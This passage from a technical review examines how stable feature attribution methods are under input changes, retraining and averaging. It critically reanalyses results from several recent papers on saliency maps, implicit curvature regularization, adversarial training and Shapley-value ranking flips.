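The filter removed most of the data. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports that, on average, 71% of ImageNet pictures kept their predicted class under noise and 55% under rotation, but fewer than 0.1% did under each of the other three changes. With 1,000 classes, predictions for unrelated pictures would agree about 0.1% of the time by chance, so the experiment seems more likely to be faulty than the networks to be this fragile. The paper also gives 553 pairs as the smallest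 retained set, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet pictures is only 40.

The COCO results are doubtful for a different reason. The researchers gave each network a new 80-class output layer and did no fine-tuning, so the predictions seem to come from an untrained layer. The ImageNet results for rotation and noise are the most useful part of the study. These are averages over the four networks:

| Method | Score under rotation | Score under noise |
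|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that filtering is essential, but they report no scores for the unfiltered pairs. They show how many comparisons would have mixed explanations of different classes, but not whether the filter changed the scores or the ranking of the methods. Within each network, they tested all four methods on the same retained pictures, so comparing the methods is fair. Comparing networks is less fair, because one network predicted the same class after rotation for 36% of the pictures and another for 68%.

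The filter also accepts a picture if its top class stays the same but the network's confidence drops sharply. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on detecting attacks against internet-connected devices, uses a stricter rule that requires the same class and a similar confidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar leave open what effect such a rule would have. The rule would exclude some changes in the model's behaviour, but the two bull mastiff pictures would still pass because their probabilities are nearly equal.

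The rotation scores have a separate problem, which is that the study compared the two maps pixel by pixel without turning the second one back. If a picture turns by 15 degrees, a correct map should turn with it, as in the equivariance tests. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves by 26 pixels, so this comparison would lower the score of even a perfectly equivariant method, especially if its maps were finely detailed.

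### Compression and other corruption in medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested ten attribution methods and eight networks under both natural corruption and worst-case changes. The images were chest X-rays, retinal scans and pictures of skin lesions. For natural corruption, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle, a grainy noise from sensors. The next table gives structural similarity for ResNet50 on the skin lesions, where its accuracy on clean pictures was 0.91. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

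| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Worst-case, up to 2 intensity levels | label held fixed | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad under natural corruption but less stable under the worst-case search. A hospital worried about compression might therefore reasonably choose Grad-CAM++, while one worried about tampering might choose SmoothGrad.

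Repetto and colleagues corrupted every test picture. Accuracy fell by 14 points under compression and 18 under speckle, so the predicted class changed for at least that share of the pictures. The reported averages appear to include these pictures, so part of the drop for Grad-CAM++ may be a proper response to a different prediction. The contrast test is less affected by this problem because accuracy hardly changed.

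SmoothGrad's maps had a similarity of about 0.62 whether the change was harmless, damaging or designed to disrupt it. This may be because SmoothGrad's own random noise makes its maps vary. Running it twice on each clean picture would test this. If those maps also had a similarity of about 0.62, the changes to the input would have added almost no further variation.

The ranking of methods also depended on how similarity was measured. Repetto and colleagues introduced a measure called agreement, which averages each map over squares of 3 by 3 pixels and compares how the total importance is distributed across the picture. They used two methods designed for transformers, AttnLRP and LibraGrad. On compressed skin pictures with one vision transformer, LibraGrad was more stable by agreement (0.79 versus 0.59), but AttnLRP was more stable by structural similarity (0.76 versus 0.42).

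### Coarse maps and the measures of stability

For many convolutional networks, Grad-CAM calculates 49 values in a 7 by 7 grid and stretches the grid over the whole picture, while the gradient has a value for each colour channel of every pixel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid filters out local disturbances, which would explain part of Grad-CAM's lead.

This effect can be large. Suppose a fine map consists of a signal that is constant within each block of 32 by 32 pixels, plus noise with nine times the signal's variance. If the noise is independent across pixels and between two such maps, the correlation between the maps is $1/(1+9) = 0.10$. Averaging each block divides the noise variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.99. A fairer test would reduce every method's map to the same grid before comparing them.

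The coarse grid protects much less against a search than against noise that differs from pixel to pixel. Averaging cancels such noise, but a search can find changes that add up. This fits the medical results, where Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.95 under lower contrast to 0.53 in the worst case, even though that search could change each pixel by only 2 levels.

A sparse map can also score better without being more stable. Structural similarity is 1 wherever both maps are blank, so two maps that are blank over the same 90% of a picture can score about 0.9 even if their bright parts have nothing in common. Euclidean distance also tends to be smaller for sparse maps. If every bright pixel has brightness 1 and moves to a place that was blank, the distance is about 14 for a map with 100 bright pixels and about 141 for a map with 10,000.

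*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* rescales its rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relationship, so these should also be read with care. Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 on ImageNet, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21. Grad-CAM's 0.97 corresponds to 0.93.

A method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, so researchers also need to test whether a stable method's explanations contain real information. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues revealed pictures piece by piece in the order of each method's scores and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. Grad-CAM did best of the eleven methods they tested on ResNet-50. Its maps therefore contain real information, although this test may favour methods that reveal whole regions at once.

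Kowsar and colleagues' stability results disagree with Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's ranking. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM had a maximum sensitivity of 0.40, while Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad had 0.15. However, the two studies used different measures, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not include a smoothed method. Kowsar and colleagues also found that infidelity varied little between methods while sensitivity varied by nearly a factor of ten, and that low values of one often came with high values of the other.

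One of their figures, a sensitivity of exactly zero for occlusion on ResNet-50, looks like a measurement error. They attribute it to occlusion's fixed sliding window, but a fixed window only guarantees the same map for the same picture, and with the same window the sensitivity was 0.467 on the vision transformer. A true zero would require the map to stay identical for every altered copy of the picture, but occlusion calculates its scores from the network's outputs, which normally change with the input.

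## Experiments that train smoother models

Some experiments hold the attribution method fixed and change the model. Researchers train a second network on the same data in a way that lowers its curvature, then run the same stability test on both networks. If the attributions change less for the smoother network, the original network's curvature contributed to the instability. Weight decay made Shapley values more stable, and softplus did the same for gradients.

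When an attribution is an exact gradient, all the curvature comes from the network, but it is unclear whether accurate prediction requires that curvature. If a network without it can be equally accurate, there is more reason to suspect, as Smilkov and colleagues did, that the gradient's fluctuations are meaningless.

### Larger learning rates and flatter minima

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) lower the curvature by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step of stochastic gradient descent moves the weights. They call this implicit curvature regularization because it adds no penalty to the loss.

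A loss with a single weight $\theta$ shows why a higher learning rate could help train a smoother model. If the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, its curvature is $\lambda$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. The weight settles at the minimum only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. Training can therefore settle in a minimum with a curvature below 400 when the learning rate is 0.005, but the curvature has to be below 4 when the rate is 0.5. For a network with a squared loss, earlier work bounds the sum of the curvatures over all the weights by $2/\eta$.

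This limit concerns the weights, but attributions depend on the input. Weights and inputs are linked because the network multiplies them together. For a single unit $g(wx)$, the slope with respect to the weight is $x\,g'(wx)$ and the slope with respect to the input is $w\,g'(wx)$. Both contain the factor $g'(wx)$, so a unit that responds weakly to its weight also responds weakly to its input, unless the weight is large compared with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine a general version of this relation with the limit on the weights:

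$$\text{input curvature} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta}$$

Here $c$ measures the size of each layer's input relative to the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the original input. For the single unit, $c = x^2/w^2$.

Their proposition is that a larger learning rate gives a lower expected input curvature. It assumes a constant learning rate, a loss with second derivatives, training that has almost converged to a stable minimum, and a $c$ that does not fall as the rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network for handwritten digits, where $c$ rose with the learning rate. The experiments used a slowly decaying rate rather than a constant one. The argument may fail for optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight.

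The proof also has a gap, because reducing the upper limit on the curvature does not guarantee a lower curvature. With $c = 1$, the limits of 400 and 4 would allow a curvature of 1 at the small learning rate and 3 at the large one. Mehrpanah and colleagues reply that the difference between the curvature and its limit shrinks as the learning rate rises. But in this example the difference shrinks from 399 to 1 and the curvature still rises.

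The proof is also limited because it keeps only the part of the Hessian that comes from the slopes of the logits. With two classes, that part changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and the paper's stability measure doesn't depend on length. With more classes, it can also rotate the gradient, because the mix of logit slopes depends on the probabilities. The case for large learning rates therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

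### Accuracy, stability and cost

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each of 500 images, they searched for a small change that rotated the attribution as far as possible while barely changing the log-probabilities. If the angle between the attributions before and after the change is $\alpha$, the sensitivity is essentially $2\sin(\alpha/2)$.

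The experiments compared the large learning rate with several alternatives. An explicit penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss. Adversarial training alters each training picture to raise the loss and then trains on the altered picture. Sharpness-aware minimization alters the weights instead, moving them to a nearby setting with higher loss before calculating each step. The table gives accuracy and the average sensitivity of the gradient.

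| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | ordinary |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | ordinary |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about four times |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | extra forward and backward pass |
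| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | extra forward and backward pass |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | ordinary |

For ResNet50, the large learning rate reduced the typical rotation from about 36 degrees to about 6. It also reduced the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of Grad-CAM from 0.22 to 0.05. Under random noise, the gradient's sensitivity fell proportionally less, from 0.23 to 0.15.

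The small learning rate may have been a weak baseline, since raising it also increased accuracy by six points. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose it so that every alternative could train without diverging. They ran the other methods at the same rate, and some of these might have done better with more tuning. To make the networks more comparable, they stopped training when the loss reached a fixed threshold. Changing the learning rate still affected more than the curvature, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature.

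The results also depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the gradient's sensitivity for a smaller ResNet from 0.35 to 0.24, but raised the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. The explicit penalty made that network's gradient less stable, with a sensitivity of 0.57. On STL10, which has few labelled pictures, a small transformer barely improved, from 0.69 to 0.65.

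### Attention maps

A transformer splits an image into patches and computes attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. Some attribution methods use these weights as scores. Standard attention applies softmax, so the weights for each patch are positive and add up to 1.

That constraint links the stability of an attention map to its entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. With four patches, an attack that moves all the attention from one patch to another changes the weights from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(0,1,0,0)$, a distance of 1.41. If the network can produce only weights close to 0.25, the map can hardly move. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the limit on how far the map can move rises as the lowest attainable entropy falls. Large learning rates make the matrices that produce the attention weights larger, which lowers that entropy. So large learning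 rates, which steady gradients, can also allow attention maps to change more.

To test whether normalization was responsible, they replaced softmax with kernelized attention. Kernelized attention applies a function called GELU to each of the two sets of numbers that softmax attention compares, then multiplies the results, without making the weights add up to 1. The next table gives sensitivities on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention through the layers.

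| Attention map | Softmax, small rate | Softmax, large rate | Kernelized, small rate | Kernelized, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large rate improved none of the five maps and made three much less stable. With kernelized attention, it improved three, left one unchanged and made the gradient-weighted map less stable. The final-layer map was still less stable than with softmax.

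Normalization can't be the whole explanation. Kernelized attention with ReLU, softplus or two other functions also removes it, but the benefit appeared only with GELU. The softmax result did not hold everywhere. On CIFAR-10, a large rate reduced the final-layer map's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00 without any change to the attention.

Some of the stability at the small rate was probably worthless, because the maps hardly distinguished one patch from another. The average entropy of the softmax attention on Imagenette was 5.26, close to the maximum of 5.27. At the large rate the entropy fell to 5.03, and the maps became less stable partly because they now highlighted particular patches.

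### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training with adversarial training, then added a smoothing block near the start of the adversarially trained network. The block blurs each feature map slightly, combines the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps.

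They tested the gradient and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Adversarial training made the maps more similar under input noise that left the prediction unchanged, and the smoothing block increased the similarity further. It also concentrated the scores on fewer pixels. But relative output stability, which divides the proportional change in the attribution by the change in the logits, got worse (lower is better). The table gives its values for the gradient.

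| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

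Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the logits barely change. Their measure, which divides the relative change in attribution by the change in logits, could produce this pattern by itself, because adversarial training makes a network's outputs steadier and so shrinks the denominator. Suppose that noise changes an ordinary network's attribution by 50% and its logits by 0.5, a ratio of 1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 20% and 0.1, the attribution is steadier but the ratio rises to 2. The measure also penalises sparse maps, because a score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. Reporting the numerator separately would show whether the attributions became less stable.

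With Gaussian smoothing, the gradient's ratio never returned to the ordinary network's level. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives two values for the smoothed network, 4.36 and 4.16, one above and one below the ordinary network's 4.25. Other filters had mixed effects. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the gradient's ratio to 10.01 but raised the ratio for Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94. The study did not add the block to an ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show what smoothing would do alone.

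The researchers also showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience gradient maps from the three networks, without telling them which network produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
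| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's. Some described the ordinary maps as too noisy. But even the best ratings were only slightly above the middle of the scale, and they don't show that the students understood the networks better. On both datasets in the survey, the networks whose maps the students trusted more made about twice as many errors as the ordinary network.

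### Stabilizing only the highest-ranked features

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents R2ET, a training method that aims to keep the top $k$ features ranked above the rest, because a reader who looks at only a few features may not care whether the other scores change.

Let $h$ be the gap between the gradient scores of features $i$ and $j$, and let $H_i$ and $H_j$ be the corresponding rows of the Hessian. A small change to the input, of length at most $\epsilon$, can reduce the gap by about $\epsilon\|H_i - H_j\|$. If the gap is 0.1, the rows differ by 4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the gap can shrink by 0.2 and the features may swap places. Training can prevent this by lowering the curvature or by widening the gap. R2ET does both:

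$$\text{classification loss} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} h_{ij} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|H\|$$

An earlier version of the paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, tests each part separately. The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top 8 (tabular datasets) or top 50 (digits and brain networks) after an attack designed to change the ranking.

| Training | Adult (income) | Bank (marketing) | COMPAS (reoffending) | Digits | Brain networks |
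|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 45.5 |
| Lower curvature only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| Wider gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 60.7 |
| Both | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 71.6 |

Lowering the curvature helped a great deal on digits and brain networks but slightly reduced the overlap on all three tabular datasets, possibly because a curvature penalty can also shrink the gaps. For example, halving every slope in a network halves both its curvature and the gaps, so the ranking is no more stable.

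Measured stability also depended on the attack. For the ordinary network on the brain data, 81% of the top features remained top features after an attack that maximised the distance between attributions, compared with 45.5% after the attack on the ranking. Testing only the distance-based attack would have made the network look far more stable.

The paper reports that R2ET retained accuracy, but Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, found a substantial loss of accuracy on a larger task. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet for two epochs, reaching 77.2% accuracy with R2ET and 82.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. They were comparing R2ET with their own method, and their preprint still contains drafting notes, so the exact figures may change.

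Jiao and colleagues also warn that matching maps do not prove a network used the same evidence both times, because the maps may be unfaithful. They reran an older method that trains a network so that its gradient-based maps match across altered copies of a picture. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 93.6% to 91.9%, and the overlap between the regions marked before and after flipping a picture stayed at 0.14.

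### Which model the attribution describes

SmoothGrad leaves the deployed network unchanged and explains a smoothed copy of it. Training a smoother network changes the deployed model itself, so an exact gradient describes the model in use. This may lower accuracy, but the user can measure any drop on test data. The error from explaining a smoothed copy is harder to detect, because the deployed network's accuracy stays the same.

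Mehrpanah and colleagues report an extreme case of explaining a substitute network instead of the original. When they replaced ReLU with softplus in the trained ResNet50, the gradient's sensitivity fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. An engineer who used the altered network only to calculate attributions would get very stable maps, but they would describe a network that could no longer classify the images.

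A stable attribution of a new network is little evidence by itself about the old one. Suppose the old model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ is almost always equal to $x_1$ in the data. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient favours $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which makes nearly the same predictions with half the squared length. The new attribution, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, is correct for the new model but wrong for the old one, which ignores $x_2$. Tikhonov regularization split the credit in the same way, but it left the model unchanged, so the split was a bias in the explanation.

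The networks in these experiments often differed by more than that. On Imagenette, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, so the two networks must have classified at least a quarter of the test pictures differently. If the old network rejected an applicant, an explanation from its replacement may give reasons that played no part in the old network's decision.

The ResNet50 trained with the large learning rate was more accurate than the one trained with the small rate, and its gradients were much steadier. High accuracy on Imagenette therefore did not require the earlier network's fluctuations, and their size depended on a training setting unrelated to the pictures. This supports the engineer who regards a ripple as an accident of training, but a network already in use still has its ripple.

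Whether the new network's attributions carry over to the old one depends partly on the attribution method, since Lin and colleagues' bound for models with similar outputs covers removal-based methods but not gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues measured stability only within each network, by comparing its attributions before and after changing the input. An engineer could test directly whether attributions carry over by removing the features that the new network's attribution ranks highest and measuring how far the old network's prediction falls. If it falls much less than it does after removing the features ranked highest by the old network's own attribution, the new attribution is a poor guide to the old network.

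## Experiments that retrain or fine-tune the model

Engineers often retrain a model for reasons other than making it smoother, such as the arrival of new data. The new model may be just as accurate as the old one and still get different attributions. The training data don't determine which of many equally good models retraining produces, and each attribution can be correct for its own model. The change in attributions therefore doesn't have to come from a flaw in the model or the attribution method.

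In that case the unstable step is training, which is also an inverse problem because it infers a model from examples. Two nearly identical features make training ill-conditioned for the same reason they made the surrogate regression ill-conditioned. In the earlier example, retraining moved the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. A perfect attribution method would report both sets correctly, so smoothing or extra samples would not help.

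### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot have three desirable properties at once. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
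- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Suppose training can produce a model $f$ in which feature $j$ scores higher than feature $k$, and a model $f'$ in which $k$ scores higher than $j$. A complete ranking must order the two features, say with $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for $f'$, but faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking therefore can't be both stable and faithful.

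The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that good models disagree about the order of the features. Caraker and colleagues justify this assumption by symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data and training treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher.

The theorem nearly restates its assumption, since one fixed ranking can't agree with two models that disagree. A critic could also reject the demand for stability, because someone explaining a deployed model has no reason to want a ranking that also fits models nobody uses. Caraker and colleagues accept that faithfulness concerns a single model, while stability concerns every model training might produce. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often real models disagree.

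### How often two features swap places

Let $D = \phi_j(f) - \phi_k(f)$ be the gap between two features' scores. Across retrained models it has an average $\Delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $D$ is roughly normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the average order is

$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, this is $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$, so 31% of retrained models reverse the order. Two models chosen at random disagree 43% of the time. If the gap is 0.08 instead, the flip rate falls to 2%.

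Correlation alone doesn't make two features swap places in the importance ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 swapped places in only 2% of models because one was clearly more important than the other.

Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half the noise. For smaller gaps, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but they observed 18%. The scores in these cases may be far from normally distributed, for example because a feature that no tree uses scores exactly zero.

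They also recommend a test for deciding which pairs to trust. The engineer trains $M$ models and divides the average gap $\bar D$ by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap in the sample. They call a pair's ranking stable if $Z$ is at least 1.96. But a high $Z$ shows only that the average gap is probably not zero. By their own formula, the flip rate is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$. A pair that just passes with 5 models would flip in about 19% of retrained models, and one that just passes with 25 would flip in 35%. Training more models makes the test easier to pass without making any single model's ranking more reliable, so the engineer should look at the flip rate itself.

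### A survey and a closer look at one dataset

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 gradient-boosted models, which combine many small decision trees, on each dataset, using a different random seed each time. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. Their introduction describes this instability as a change in the most important feature, but the survey counted any correlated pair, however unimportant its features.

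The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could fail. The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because testing only 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is near 10%. But the survey can also overestimate the share, because a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the 10% threshold by chance 7.5% of the time. If 20 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would cross it is 79%.

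The breast cancer data contain 30 features, which form 435 pairs, measured on 569 tumours. Across 50 models, each trained and tested on a different random split, 37% of pairs had flip rates above 10%. When the researchers kept the split fixed and changed only the seed, the share was 23%. They attribute the difference to the test set, over which they average the scores. But a new split also changes which tumours the model learns from, so only the 23% figure isolates the randomness of training.

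The randomness in training comes from drawing a random sample of rows or columns for each tree. When the researchers turned sampling off, all 50 models gave identical rankings. When every model used the same seed but a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the sampling inside training varied.

The paper's sample code changes only the seed between models. Caraker and colleagues give 0.8 as the default row-sampling rate of XGBoost, the boosting software they used, but the default is 1, which means no sampling. Anyone who copies the code would therefore train 25 identical models and get a misleading report that every pair is stable.

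### Separating the model's variance from the method's

The same researchers trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data and explained them with Kernel SHAP, which adds randomness of its own. To measure that randomness, they also ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on a single network, with a new background sample each time.

| What varied | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Average flip rate |
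|---|---|---|
| Network | 380 of 435 | 28% |
| Background of 50 rows | 47 of 435 | 3% |
| Background of 200 rows | 18 of 435 | 2% |

"Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample, swapped places in 40% of the networks. They never swapped when only the background changed, so sampling noise does not explain their swaps.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that model variation outweighs sampling noise by about eight to one, but that ratio compares numbers of pairs above a threshold, not amounts of variance. The noise could also be larger for a different network, and the result may not extend to large datasets, where Hwang and colleagues found that new backgrounds usually caused more disagreement than retraining.

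A crossed design measures both sources together. The engineer trains several models, draws several backgrounds and runs the method on every combination. For model $i$ and background $j$, the gap between two features' scores is

$$D_{ij} = \mu + m_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $m_i$ is the effect of the model and $b_j$ is the effect that a background has on all models. The remainder $e_{ij}$ covers cases where a background affects one model differently from the others. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total:

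$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Suppose three models and three backgrounds give these gaps, in hundredths:

| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Model B | −5 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Model C | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Model A always ranks the first feature higher, and model B always ranks the second higher. For model C, the order depends on the background.

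The remainder in each cell is the gap minus its row and column averages, plus the overall average. For model A and background 1, this gives $4 - 5 - (-1) + 1 = 1$. The nine squared remainders add up to 6, and dividing by $(3-1)(3-1) = 4$ gives $\sigma_e^2 = 1.5$.

The variance of the three model averages is 16. Each is an average over three backgrounds, so this figure includes a third of the remainder's variance, or 0.5, and $\sigma_m^2 = 16 - 0.5 = 15.5$. The background averages have a variance of 4, and the same correction gives $\sigma_b^2 = 3.5$. The total variance is 20.5, of which the model accounts for 76% and the choice of background for 24%. Using the full training set as the background would remove that 24%. Estimates from three models are very rough, so a real study would need more models.

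The attribution method may be ill-conditioned even when the design assigns much of the instability to the model. If the outputs of two retrained networks differ only by a tiny ripple, their Shapley values would hardly differ, but their gradients could differ substantially, and the design would assign that difference to the model. Repeating the design with a second attribution method on the same models would reveal this.

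Caraker and colleagues made a simpler comparison of this kind on the breast cancer data. With TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for tree models without sampling subsets of features, 41% of pairs were unstable. With permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model predicts, 91% were. Because 97% of the pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, they conclude that correlated features, not the method, cause the instability. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so an overlap of about 91% would arise by chance. More than half of those pairs were stable under TreeSHAP. Part of that difference is probably noise from the shuffling, which a crossed design would have measured.

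### Averaging over models

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces much of the instability in boosted trees to sequential training, in which each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. If training happens to pick one of two correlated features early, that feature keeps an advantage through many later trees and receives most of the attribution. A random forest trains its trees independently, so this advantage should average out within one model.

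Caraker and colleagues' theory predicts that, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, a boosted model splits on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the other. In their experiments they measured a much weaker preference, with a ratio of 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

Both papers recommend DASH, which trains $M$ models and averages each feature's importance over them. The noise in the average gap falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so the flip rate of the averaged ranking becomes $\Phi(-|\Delta|\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$.

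In its executive summary, *The Attribution Impossibility* advises averaging 25 or more models to bring the flip rate below 1%. Other results in the paper are less favourable. In one comparison on synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. The paper supports the 1% claim with a figure, but the caption refers to the scores' coefficient of variation, which measures their spread, not the flip rate.

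The next table shows the hardest pair of features in the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area". The second row applies the formula with the paper's estimate that the gap is 0.15 times the noise.

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported flip rate | 45% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Flip rate from the formula | 44% | 42% | 37% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

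The zero at 50 probably results from how the groups were drawn. Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models for this test and do not explain how they drew the groups. If they did not repeat models within a group, every group of 50 contains the same models and gives the same result. Two groups of 25 would also share about half their models, so the 30% may be too low.

The paper's sample-size formula requires about 120 models to bring the flip rate for perimeter and area down to 5%. But the researchers average over 50 models and treat the resulting order, perimeter (0.940) above area (0.901), as the true one. On their test, $Z$ would be $0.15 \times \sqrt{50} = 1.06$, well below the required 1.96.

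Averaging does not produce ties either. If two features are equally important, $\Delta$ is zero and the flip rate of the averaged ranking stays at 50% however many models the engineer trains. The two averages get closer together, but one is almost always slightly ahead. The paper's theory gets exact ties by assuming that each feature is favoured in the same number of models. In practice, the engineer has to set a rule for declaring a tie.

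The averaged attribution may also describe none of the models. Averaging the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is wrong for both models. Caraker and colleagues intend DASH for questions about what models of this kind tend to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

An engineer who needs a single attribution that is stable and correct could deploy the average of the models' outputs. Shapley values are linear in the output, so averaging the signed Shapley values of the $M$ models gives the exact Shapley values of the averaged model, if all the calculations use the same background. DASH doesn't have this property because it averages absolute values. For example, scores of 1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1. Deploying the averaged model requires running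 all $M$ models for every prediction.

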